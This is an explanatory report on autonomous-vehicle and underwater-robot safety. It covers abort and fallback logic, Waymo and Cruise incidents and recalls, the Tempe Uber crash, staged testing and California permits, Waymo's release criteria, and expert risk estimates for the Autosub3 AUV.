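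Poor sensor data can also make the checks fail. In a separate simulation study, Costello ran 729 combinations of errors in direction, elevation and range from an infrared sensor and a radar to find a measurable threshold beyond which data on the machine's surroundings are too poor to support a decision. A monitor could use such a threshold to stop relying on rules that need better data than the sensors can provide.

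### How an AUV aborts a mission

An AUV's monitor can be simpler than a car's, because many of its checks compare one reading with one limit. It typically tracks depth, height above the seabed, elapsed time, battery charge and leaks. The pipeline survey in the previous section illustrates how engineers might set these limits.

**Depth.** The margin between the 400-metre depth limit and the hull's 500-metre rating allows for error in the pressure sensor and for the extra depth the vehicle reaches while it levels off. A monitor can stop a powered dive, but a vehicle that has lost propulsion and is heavier than the water it displaces will rise only if it sheds weight.

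**Altitude.** A downward-pointing echo sounder measures the vehicle's height above the seabed. Suppose the vehicle travels at 1.5 m/s and takes four seconds to begin climbing. It covers 6 metres before it climbs, and over that distance a seabed sloping up at 20 degrees rises about 2.2 metres. The minimum altitude must exceed this rise plus the sounder's error. A vehicle that can climb at no more than 20 degrees will eventually hit a steeper slope if the slope is long enough. The sounder also cannot detect a ledge ahead, so the vehicle needs a forward-looking sonar or a larger margin.

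A mission timer ends the dive if the vehicle has not finished by a set time, and another timer can end it after too long without a message from the ship. The vehicle's computer must also send a signal every few seconds to a separate circuit, called a watchdog, which begins an abort if the signals stop. This protects against a frozen program that could not report its own failure.

The response depends on the fault. If the battery is low, the vehicle may end the survey and travel to a meeting point. If the fault is more serious, it can stop its motor and float up, provided the crew has ballasted it to be slightly lighter than water. The last resort is a drop weight, a heavy piece of metal that an electromagnet or another release holds against the hull. Designers often make the weight fall when power fails, so the release does not depend on the failed equipment.

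If the vehicle then rises at 0.3 m/s, it needs about 22 minutes to surface from 400 metres. A current of 0.5 m/s carries it roughly 670 metres in that time. At the surface it can send its position by satellite, and the ship can collect it. The method has limits even in open water. Dropping a 15-kilogram lead weight provides only about 13.6 kilograms of lift, so if the vehicle was neutrally buoyant before the leak, a little over 13 litres of water cancels that lift. The leak detector therefore has to trigger the release early. The vehicle could also rise into the path of a ship.

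Under ice, the same abort leaves the vehicle against the ice, without satellite contact and possibly out of the ship's reach. Engineers therefore have to change the logic so that a minor fault sends the vehicle back towards open water with the weight still attached. From 20 kilometres under the ice, the return takes about 3.7 hours at 1.5 m/s, and the vehicle needs a working motor, battery and navigation throughout. The Simplex design relies on a backup much simpler than the main controller, but under ice the backup needs most of the same equipment.

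### Floodwater and road works

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, drove into floodwater, which carried it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had got stuck in floodwater in the city earlier that month.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, contains Waymo's account of the incident. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit, but responded too weakly, continuing at reduced speed. The recall describes the same defect, in which the system may slow for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall*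 (2026) suggests that Waymo had overcorrected, because earlier versions had sometimes stopped in traffic for small puddles. That is a guess, though it fits the trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards.

Waymo immediately narrowed the operating envelope. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The May recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report. The interim measure depended on learning about the risk before a car reached the water. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reported that during a sudden storm on 20 May, in which debris had clogged the drains, a Waymo car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before the company's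 other triggers took effect. A weather alert would also not warn of flooding from a burst water main. Waymo did not answer when the Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked about that case for *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

Waymo then paused service in six southern cities, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). By September it had updated its software to detect floodwater better and its alerts to react faster to heavy rain, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxi after April flooding incident* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reported that by October the company said it had fixed the problems. On 18 November, Waymo suspended its San Francisco service during a storm. Campbell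 (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, describes several cars that could not cope with flooded streets and caused traffic jams. The fix had evidently not enabled the fleet to keep operating during a flood, although a car blocking a street is much safer than one in a creek.

Other Waymo incidents may have involved a failure to recognise conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo gave two possible reasons: the software had failed to recognise the zone, or it had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better detection alone would not correct the second error. The company restricted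 freeway driving and changed the software to recognise the zones, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one.

A monitor can also estimate how reliable the detector is in current conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do this for their parking system with a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another. During operation, software enters the measured rain, fog and light into the network, along with the uncertainty in the detector and its data. The network then estimates the probability that the detector is working correctly and the uncertainty of that estimate. An engineer could make the car slow down or stop when the probability falls too low. But the network can only account for conditions it includes, and its road surfaces are limited to wet, snow-covered, and sand or gravel, so it omits flooding.

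### When the fallback causes harm

A car that reaches a minimal risk condition may still be unsafe. SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the term, leaves open whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue that a vehicle must consider its surroundings to minimise risk, and that the minimal risk manoeuvre can be unsafe even then.

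On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise told NHTSA in its recall report that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and so had made the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

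Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, since a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The Cruise software applied this rule to the wrong kind of crash. A fallback that moves the car relies on the software correctly detecting what is around and beneath the car, and after a collision the software may get this wrong. Suppose that moving would do 1,000 times as much harm to a trapped person as staying put would do, on average, to other traffic. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is trapped is below one in 1,000. The car should usually wait for a person to check on a slow city street, where a stopped car does little harm, but the decision is harder on a motorway at night, where waiting is more dangerous.

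Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, had a milder version of the problem as a Waymo passenger in the Atlanta storm. She said the car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. The car later drove into a flooded road at normal speed, then got stuck again under a bridge, where it had taken the lane with more water.

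### Remote help and lost connections

People in an operations centre can help when a car's automated driving system cannot determine how to proceed. In remote assistance, they give information or advice, such as a route around an obstacle, and the system continues to drive. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over a radio link. A reliable link matters far more in remote driving, because even a short interruption leaves the car without a driver.

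Brettin and colleagues describe a car that calls an operator for help at a construction site outside its ODD. The operator starts guiding it through, but the connection fails halfway. The operator can no longer control the car, and the automated system may be unable to carry out its own fallback because it is in conditions it wasn't designed for. SAE J3016 treats a lost link during remote driving as a matter for a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in the lane, which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition.

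When the car stops in its lane, braking harder shortens its stopping distance but makes a collision from behind more likely. Suppose the car is travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h), and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in about 12 metres, but the driver behind needs a gap of 25 metres. If it brakes at 3 m/s², a gap of about 7 metres is enough, but the car travels 33 metres before it stops, possibly into the workers or equipment that led it to ask for help. In earlier simulations of a lost connection on a city street, some of the same researchers found that braking in a straight line could be unsafe for this reason.

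Under one proposal, a car would accept remote help only where it could reach a minimal risk condition without the link. A dedicated on-board system would carry out the manoeuvre, and remote operation would be limited to situations that system could handle. Developers would no longer have to prove that a mobile network never fails, which is close to impossible. The proposal is so far a concept with a worked example, and the on-board system would need to detect workers and barriers in the same places where the main system fails to. Waymo's remedy for its construction-zone recall raises the same difficulty, since it includes more remote assistance for cars that have entered such a zone.

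Remote assistance can also fail while every connection works, if too many cars ask for help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars reached junctions with dead traffic lights and asked staff to confirm how to proceed. The requests overwhelmed the staff and cars stalled in traffic, as SFist reported. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 cars each need help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. That is about four hours of work per hour, which 20 people can easily handle if the requests are spread out. If all 500 cars ask at once, the same 20 people need 12.5 minutes to answer them, and the last cars wait at a junction for about that long.

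## Staged testing of road vehicles, from simulation to driverless service

A developer first tries an automated driving system where its mistakes harm nobody, and moves it closer to ordinary traffic as evidence builds up. Each move puts more people at risk but also uncovers problems that earlier tests could not. The usual order is as follows.

| Stage | Risk it adds | What it can reveal | Evidence that opens the next gate |
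|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | None to the public | Planning errors across a huge number of situations | Passes in set scenarios, on a simulator checked against real tests |
| Replay of recorded drives | None to the public | Objects that the detector misses in real sensor data | Miss rates within limits and no worse than the previous version's |
| Closed track | Injury to test staff | Faults in brakes, sensors and the car's computer | Repeated passes in staged conflicts |
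| Public roads with a safety driver | Harm to others if the driver reacts late | Situations that nobody thought to stage | Enough miles across the ODD, and few takeovers that prevented a crash |
| Driverless, without passengers | Nobody aboard can correct a mistake | Whether fallbacks and remote assistance work | Few stranded cars and no more collisions than predicted |
| Employee rides | Injury to passengers | Problems with pick-ups, doors and seat belts | Reliable trips and a working emergency plan |
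| Small public service | Riders who do not know the system | Misuse, and trips to awkward places | Results that match the predictions |
| More hours, areas and vehicles | More exposure and new conditions | Rare events and faults that affect many cars at once | A new review for each expansion |

Real programmes do not always follow the stages in order. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. The practitioners described returning to simulation as the software and scenarios changed. They decided when to move to the next stage partly from measured results and partly from experience, and deadlines and budgets limited how much they tested. The researchers recruited seven of the nine through their own contacts, so the sample may not represent the industry.

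### Checking a simulator against reality

Simulation provides far more driving than any fleet can. Waymo (2024) told a California regulator that it had driven tens of millions of autonomous miles on public roads and tens of billions in simulation. Engineers can make a simulated child run out from behind a van thousands of times, changing the speed and timing slightly each time.

How realistic the simulator must be depends on the test. According to Song and colleagues' interviewees, a simulator that is good enough for testing route planning may be useless for testing perception, because shadows and reflections are hard to reproduce. The software can also change between the laboratory and the car. Engineers often compress a neural network to fit the vehicle's smaller computer, and one interviewee warned that the compressed network may behave differently.

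To check a simulator, engineers can stage a scenario several times on a track, reproduce it in the simulator and compare speeds, distances and braking times. Suppose a car on the track stops an average of 3 metres short of a dummy, and between 2.6 and 3.4 metres short in most runs. A simulated gap of 3.2 metres is within the normal variation, but a gap of 4.5 metres suggests that the simulated brakes or tyres perform better than the real ones.

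A simulator can agree with track tests in most scenarios and still miss most of the collisions. Suppose engineers run 200 scenarios both on the track and in the simulator, and the car hits the dummy in ten of the track runs. The simulator predicts only four of those collisions, plus four that did not happen on the track. The two agree in 190 of the 200 scenarios, or 95%, but the simulator has missed six of the ten collisions. Engineers therefore need to count missed collisions separately, using scenarios that they did not use to tune the simulator. They also have to repeat the check for rain and for darkness, because a good match in dry daylight is weak evidence of a good match in either condition.

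### Replaying recorded drives

In replay, engineers run new software on sensor recordings from earlier drives. This tests detection well because the images are real. If the new version misses a cyclist that the old one found, the engineers can see it immediately.

Replay is less useful for testing how the car drives, because the recorded traffic cannot respond. If the new software brakes two seconds earlier than the car did in the recording, the recorded car behind passes through the simulated car. The camera images also still show the view from the car's original position. Engineers can replace the recorded traffic with simulated road users that react, and rebuild the scene so that the software can view it from other positions. Song and colleagues' interviewees mentioned 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs, but said that materials, reflections and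 objects that change shape remain difficult.

### Staged conflicts on a closed track

Track tests use a car's real brakes, tyres and sensors, and engineers can use dummies in place of pedestrians. Nuro, which makes driving software, used a closed course in Las Vegas to test cars with nobody aboard. The tests included pedestrians crossing and other vehicles failing to give way, according to Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026).

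*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that a badly designed test can pass a system that should fail (false acceptance) or fail one that should pass (false rejection). A car travelling at 14 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop. If a test dummy steps out 80 metres ahead, almost any system will pass. If it steps out 8 metres ahead, even a perfect system cannot stop in time. Tests between these distances reveal the most about the software.

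Waymo compares its system with a model of a human driver in conflicts that another road user starts. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes these tests as one of several methods the company used before offering driverless rides in San Francisco and Phoenix. The modeled driver is unimpaired and watching the conflict, which makes the benchmark demanding because real drivers are sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

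### The safety driver and the Tempe crash

On public roads, the car encounters people who have not been briefed on how to act around it. A safety driver is supposed to keep the software's mistakes from hurting them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that Waymo's vehicles had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads since 2009, most of them with a trained operator in the driver's seat.

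The safety driver's job becomes harder as the software improves. If a car averages 25 mph and needs help once every 5,000 miles, the driver watches for about 200 hours between interventions and may then have only a second or two to react.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, reported that the road was dry and had street lighting. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software first classified her as a vehicle, according to Fortune's (2019) report on the NTSB findings. She was outside a crosswalk, and the investigators found that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software kept changing its classification and could not predict her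 path. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive.

At 20 m/s, close to its actual speed, the car would cover 112 metres in 5.6 seconds and need about 29 metres to stop if it braked at 7 m/s². With 1.2 seconds left, it had only 24 metres, but full braking would still have cut the impact speed to about 8 m/s. The investigators found that by then the situation exceeded what Uber had designed its braking to handle. The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking did not operate while Uber's computer was driving.

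The safety driver was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. An attentive driver might have prevented the crash, but Uber relied on one person to compensate for a gap in its design without ensuring that she was watching the road.

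Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is weak evidence of general improvement, because engineers who have studied a particular crash can be expected to correct how the software handles it. The NTSB recommended that the federal road-safety regulator require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing automated driving systems on public roads.

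### What would have happened without the takeover

Many takeovers prevent nothing worse than a clumsy lane change, while others prevent a crash. To tell them apart, engineers re-simulate each one:

1. They load the recording of the seconds before the takeover into the simulator.
2. They remove the safety driver's steering and braking, and let the software continue.
3. They run the scene many times, varying how quickly the other road users react.
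4. They record how often a collision follows, and at what speed.

If *C* is the number of actual collisions, *pᵢ* is the estimated probability that takeover *i* prevented one, and *M* is the number of miles, then the predicted collision rate without a safety driver is

(*C* + Σ *pᵢ*) / *M*

Suppose a fleet has one collision and 400 takeovers in 200,000 miles. In re-simulation, the probability of a collision without the takeover is zero for 380 of the takeovers, 0.1 for 15 and 0.5 for five. These probabilities add up to 4 expected collisions. Adding the actual collision gives a predicted rate of 5 per 200,000 miles, or 25 per million. If the simulated road users are too good at getting out of the way and the true probabilities are twice as high, the rate is 45 per million, so the result depends heavily on the model of human reactions.

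Waymo's 2020 paper applied this approach to 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix. It counted 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated.

### Why takeover counts compare companies badly

For years, California published annual figures for takeovers, which the industry calls disengagements, and people used them to rank companies. Suppose companies A and B each drive 100,000 miles, and A has 50 takeovers while B has ten. A tests in a busy city centre and tells its safety drivers to intervene whenever they have doubts. B tests on quiet suburban roads and tells its drivers to wait. Re-simulation shows that one of A's takeovers prevented a collision, compared with three of B's. B looks five times better on takeovers but three times worse on prevented collisions, and neither comparison accounts for the difference in roads.

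Ranking companies by this count also rewards the wrong behaviour, because a company can improve its figure by having drivers hesitate before taking over or by testing on easier streets. The count is more useful for comparing one company's results over time if its routes and driver instructions stay the same, although even then a fall may mean that drivers have come to trust the system too much. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees complained that developers rarely share comparable results, sensor details or evaluation procedures. California's 2026 rules focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. These measures also need context, since hard braking may be the right response to a child in the road.

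### Removing the safety driver

Engineers learn little about a car's fallbacks while a safety driver is aboard, because the driver usually takes over before the car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Driverless tests show whether the car stops somewhere sensible and whether remote staff can get it moving again. Running the first of these tests without passengers reduces the number of people who could be hurt, but pedestrians and other drivers face the same danger as they would from an occupied car.

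Employee rides add the problems of carrying people, such as a door left open or a passenger who needs help. Employees know the car is experimental and can report faults precisely, though they may feel pressure from their employer to take part. Members of the public are less predictable. They may be drunk, leave a child unattended or ask to stop on a dangerous corner, and their demand determines where and when the cars drive.

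Expanding a service brings different risks. A car that did well in a dry city may have trouble in one with heavier rain, and a larger fleet can overwhelm its remote staff, as Waymo's did during the 2025 San Francisco power cut.

### California's permit stages

California has made several of these stages compulsory. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to test its cars under controlled conditions that simulate each intended ODD as closely as practicable before any testing on public roads. The April 2026 revision requires the following mileage.

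| Next stage | Cars and other light vehicles | Heavy goods vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a test driver | 500,000 miles with a test driver, at least 100,000 of them in California |
| Commercial deployment | Another 50,000 miles of driverless testing | Another 500,000 miles of driverless testing |

Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles before driverless testing. Before driverless commercial deployment, light vehicles need a total of 100,000 miles and heavy ones need one million, including 200,000 in California, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, and outside experts may help the DMV review it. During testing, the manufacturer may carry members of the public but may not charge them.

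The rules for test drivers address some of the weaknesses that Tempe exposed. Each driver needs a clean record, defensive-driving training and experience suited to the maturity of the system. The driver must know the system's limits and be able to take control immediately. These rules improve selection and training but do not prevent a trained driver's attention from drifting.

The required 50,000 miles are easy to reach, since a fleet of 100 cars could cover them at 500 miles per car. That total is far too small to measure the rate of fatal crashes. The requirement that the miles cover the whole ODD is more demanding and should prevent a company from driving one easy route repeatedly. A developer could still meet it with very little driving in fog, so the DMV has to examine the safety case and the test data as well.

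Approval for one ODD does not automatically extend to another. A light-vehicle manufacturer must drive at least 25,000 autonomous miles before applying to change certain conditions of its driverless testing permit. A passenger service also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. After the DMV approved a larger area in March 2025, Waymo sent the commission a revised passenger safety plan and asked it to act on the expansion. The 2026 revision lets the DMV restrict fleet size, location, speed or operation in bad weather when safety requires it (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026), so the DMV can respond to a problem without suspending a whole service.

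### Waymo's release criteria

Companies also set internal gates. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to review a new release, meaning a particular combination of software, hardware and planned use.

| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
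| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and the likely harm |
| Verification and validation | Requirements that the release has not yet passed |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and unnecessary slowing |
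| Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones appear |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Known risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
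| Field safety | New hazards from cars already in operation |

The company sets a target for each criterion before the review. Specialists report on the results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. No single criterion outranks the others, although individual events have blocked or restricted deployments, according to the paper.

The board also decides how widely to use the release. It can leave dense fog out of the ODD, update a few cars first, limit total mileage, or allow fewer miles in a city where conditions are less certain. Suppose reviewers predict one serious collision per 5 million miles but think the true rate could be five times higher. If they cap the first phase at 500,000 miles, they should expect 0.1 serious collisions, or 0.5 at the higher rate. If the fleet drove 2 million miles before anyone reviewed the results, the expected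 number at the higher rate would be two.

Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, and that nobody can yet combine such different risks into a single figure. That is a fair point, since there is no obvious way to weigh a security flaw against a stranded car. But without targets, outsiders can see what Waymo measures and still not know how bad a result would have to be to stop a release. The team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who run the tests, but both work for Waymo. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show readiness.

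The April 2026 floods exposed a gap in this process, since Waymo had approved software that could drive into deep water. The company's same-day restrictions were the kind of response the field-safety criterion calls for, but they came only after the fault had occurred on a public road.

### Two routes to driverless operation

In late 2026, Hyundai-backed Motional opened its first driverless commercial service, while the partnership of Uber, Lucid and Nuro began driverless tests.

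| | Motional, Las Vegas | Uber, Lucid and Nuro, Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| With a person at the wheel | Public rides from December 2022, and again from March 2026 | Tests from December 2025 |
| Driverless operation | Tests by 2022, paid public rides from 2 December 2026 | Tests from November 2026 |
| First area | Downtown, the Strip and shopping districts | Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale |
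| Next step | A larger area and fleet | Employee rides, then public service in early 2027 |

Motional took much longer than planned to launch a driverless service. Reuters' *Uber, Motional launch robotaxi service in Las Vegas* reported in December 2022 that Motional had been testing cars without safety drivers for a couple of years, and that Uber and Motional hoped to offer driverless rides to the public in 2023. Motional later paused the rollout to redesign its system around large AI models, according to BOL News' *Hyundai-backed Motional launches its first driverless Uber robotaxi service in Las Vegas*. After such a redesign, old recordings are still useful for replay, but the old software's safety record is much weaker evidence about the new software.

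Motional started with a small fleet, which CNA's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas* put at fewer than a dozen cars and BOL News at about 24. The service excludes highways and the airport. Motional has driven more than a million autonomous miles in Las Vegas but will not disclose how many were without a safety driver. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, reviewed Motional's safety case programme and found that it followed an industry best practice, according to Megamodo's *Robotaxi Hyundai IONIQ 5 senza conducente su Uber a Las Vegas* (2026). This finding supports the way Motional assesses its safety argument but does not directly measure how safely the cars drive.

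The partners received California's driverless testing permit in May 2026 and began the tests in the Bay Area about six months later, according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*. Infobae reported that the public launch had slipped from late 2026, partly because Nuro wanted to refine the product and needed final permits. The new fleet of more than 100 cars has different hardware and software from the cars that carried safety drivers, so the developers have to show that the earlier results still apply, for example by repeating track tests and replaying old recordings on the new system.

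### People who never agreed to take part

Road trials put some risk on people who, like Herzberg, have not agreed to it and may not know that a test is under way. An Uber customer in Las Vegas can refuse a robotaxi and ask for a human driver, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*, but a pedestrian crossing in front of the car has no such choice.

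Developers reply that the purpose of testing is to save lives. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) sets out the company's aim of reducing traffic injuries and deaths while carefully managing risk as it expands. The NTSB has also told Congress that automated vehicles could significantly reduce crashes, noting that 36,560 people died on US highways in 2018 and linking most of those deaths to human error. If the technology eventually prevents many deaths, a long delay would also lead to deaths. Human drivers, including learners, already put others at risk without their consent.

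The comparison with learners is persuasive only if test cars are about as safe as ordinary traffic. In 2018, the United States had about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of a death in 50,000 miles of testing is about one in 1,800. For a test car ten times as dangerous, the chance would be about one in 180 over the same distance and roughly one in nine over a million miles. A small trial therefore adds little total risk, but a long one with a poor system or an inattentive safety driver could add a lot. The possible benefits would come later and to other people, so they do not compensate someone who is injured during the trial.

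Nobody can ask every pedestrian for consent, so public authorities have to decide for them. California requires manufacturers to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, and it can restrict or revoke permits. But state agencies issue those permits, so residents of a test area have little direct say. Developers have a stronger case for testing on public roads if they have already looked for the same faults in safer settings. Uber, for example, could have tested its cars on a closed track with a dummy crossing outside a crosswalk before it relied on a safety driver to notice a real pedestrian doing so.

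## Staged trials of undersea robots, worked through on Autosub3

Unlike a test car, an AUV cannot carry a safety driver, so its operators protect it mainly by choosing where to run it. They start where they can recover a broken vehicle, and have to decide how much running there justifies a mission under ice, where recovery is usually impossible. Engineers at the National Oceanography Centre (NOC) in Southampton published an unusually full account of how they decided this for Autosub3, a 6.7-metre AUV that they sent beneath an Antarctic glacier in 2009.

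### The loss of Autosub2

NOC lost an earlier vehicle, Autosub2, on 16 February 2005, during its second mission under an ice shelf. An ice shelf is the floating edge of an ice sheet and is far too thick for a ship to break. According to Griffiths and Trembanis, Autosub2 was under 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from the seaward edge of the Fimbul ice shelf in Antarctica.

Nobody could recover the wreck, so the board of inquiry had to estimate the cause. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, gives two equally likely explanations: an abort command, which under ice leaves a vehicle with nowhere to surface, or a loss of power. The board thought the underlying fault most probably came from manufacture or assembly (52%) or maintenance (25%), and less probably from design (14%), operations (7%) or external factors (1%). It urged particular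 attention to electrical connectors and harnesses, because the vehicle had so many connections and places where water could leak in.

The board accepted that the team's engineering practices were sound but called the lack of formal reliability and risk-assessment procedures a major management weakness. Its key recommendations included a risk-management strategy suited to an AUV group and a reliability analysis before any future Autosub campaign.

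In *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, Brito and Griffiths describe the process NOC developed. The vehicle's "responsible owner", NOC's Director, first sets an acceptable probability of losing it, based on the costs of buying, operating and replacing it. The lead scientist then lists the missions, with their distances and surroundings, and the engineers estimate the probability of loss. If the estimate is above the Director's limit, the team must reduce the risk or drop missions. The road developers in the previous section rarely publish a numerical threshold like this for release.

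### Sixty-three faults and eight experts

Autosub3 had never been lost, so the engineers could not calculate its loss rate from past losses. They had a log of 63 faults and incidents from 39 missions between 2005 and 2007. Ten of those missions were free of faults, and the longest covered 302.5 kilometres. After four more missions in 2008, the log contained 67 faults in about 2,184 kilometres, or roughly one every 32 kilometres. Autosub2 had averaged one every 42 kilometres, though NOC had deliberately put Autosub3 through severe tests. At Autosub3's rate, the engineers could expect about two faults on a 60-kilometre mission. The risk under ice depended on how many of those faults would be fatal there.

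Gwyn Griffiths of NOC had first made that judgement alone, which critics considered too insular. Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, therefore asked ten outside experts, with between 18 months and 24 years of experience. Eight of them estimated the probability of losing the vehicle given each fault, in each of four settings. The other two answered a differently worded questionnaire, and their answers were not used in the risk model. The journal version, *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010), therefore refers to eight experts and the same 63 faults.

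The open-water setting was away from coasts and shipping lanes, and no deeper than the hull could withstand. The coastal setting was a busy bay up to 40 metres deep, with tidal currents of 1 to 1.5 m/s. For sea ice, the experts had to assume ice less than a year old and 0.3 to 2 metres thick, with ridges reaching 15 metres down. They also had to assume a ship that could break 2-metre ice at 2 knots. An ice shelf is typically 180 metres thick at its seaward edge, and the chance of recovering a stranded vehicle from beneath it is close to zero.

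The experts also learned that only two AUVs had ever attempted missions under an ice shelf, and that both had been lost. Such information can help people calibrate their answers, but two losses are a very small sample and may have pushed the ice-shelf estimates upwards.

### The homing fault in four settings

On mission 387, Autosub3 was supposed to home in on an acoustic signal but headed off in an uncontrolled direction. The crew stopped it with an acoustic command. They traced the problem to an uncalibrated receiver array and a message that had gone missing on the vehicle's internal network. The experts gave these probabilities that the same fault would lose the vehicle:

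| Setting | Lowest answer | Highest answer | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.021 |
| Coastal water | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.052 |
| Sea ice | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.147 |
| Ice shelf | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.478 |

For the same fault, the pooled estimate under the ice shelf is about 23 times the one for open water. Adam Skarke, one of the experts, gave 0.001 for open water, where he expected the crew to lose a runaway vehicle only if its acoustic beacon also failed. He gave 0.01 near the coast, where the vehicle could hit a boat or the shore, and 0.05 among icebergs, where it could hit the ice. He gave 0.5 for the ice shelf because a vehicle that turned towards it might disappear beneath it, and he rated his confidence in that answer at 1 on a scale of 1 to 5.

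Brito and colleagues used these confidence ratings as weights. If expert *i* gives probability *pᵢ* with weight *wᵢ*, the pooled estimate is

*p* = Σ *wᵢpᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

For the homing fault in open water, the weighted answers add up to 0.662 and the weights to 32, so the estimate is 0.021. One expert's answer of 0.1, given with full confidence, accounts for 0.5 of the 0.662. Without that answer, the estimate would be 0.006. Applying the same formula to the published answers for the other settings gives about 0.03, 0.13 and 0.45, somewhat below the figures in the table. The third decimal place means little, but the risk still rises sharply from open water to the ice shelf.

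A logarithmic pool, which multiplies the experts' answers instead of adding them, gives lower figures for this fault, including 0.24 under the ice shelf. Brito and colleagues rejected it because a single answer of zero makes the whole product zero, and at least one expert had answered zero for 35 of the 63 faults in open water. They used the ordinary weighted average instead, and acknowledged that it was the more pessimistic choice.

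### Optimists and pessimists

The experts' answers ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, so the average of 0.478 describes the panel poorly. Brito and colleagues noticed that the experts tended to fall into two camps, and built an optimistic and a pessimistic model for each setting. For the ice shelf, the optimistic model used the answers of only two experts, Clayton Jones and Tom Curtin, and the pessimistic model used those of the other six.

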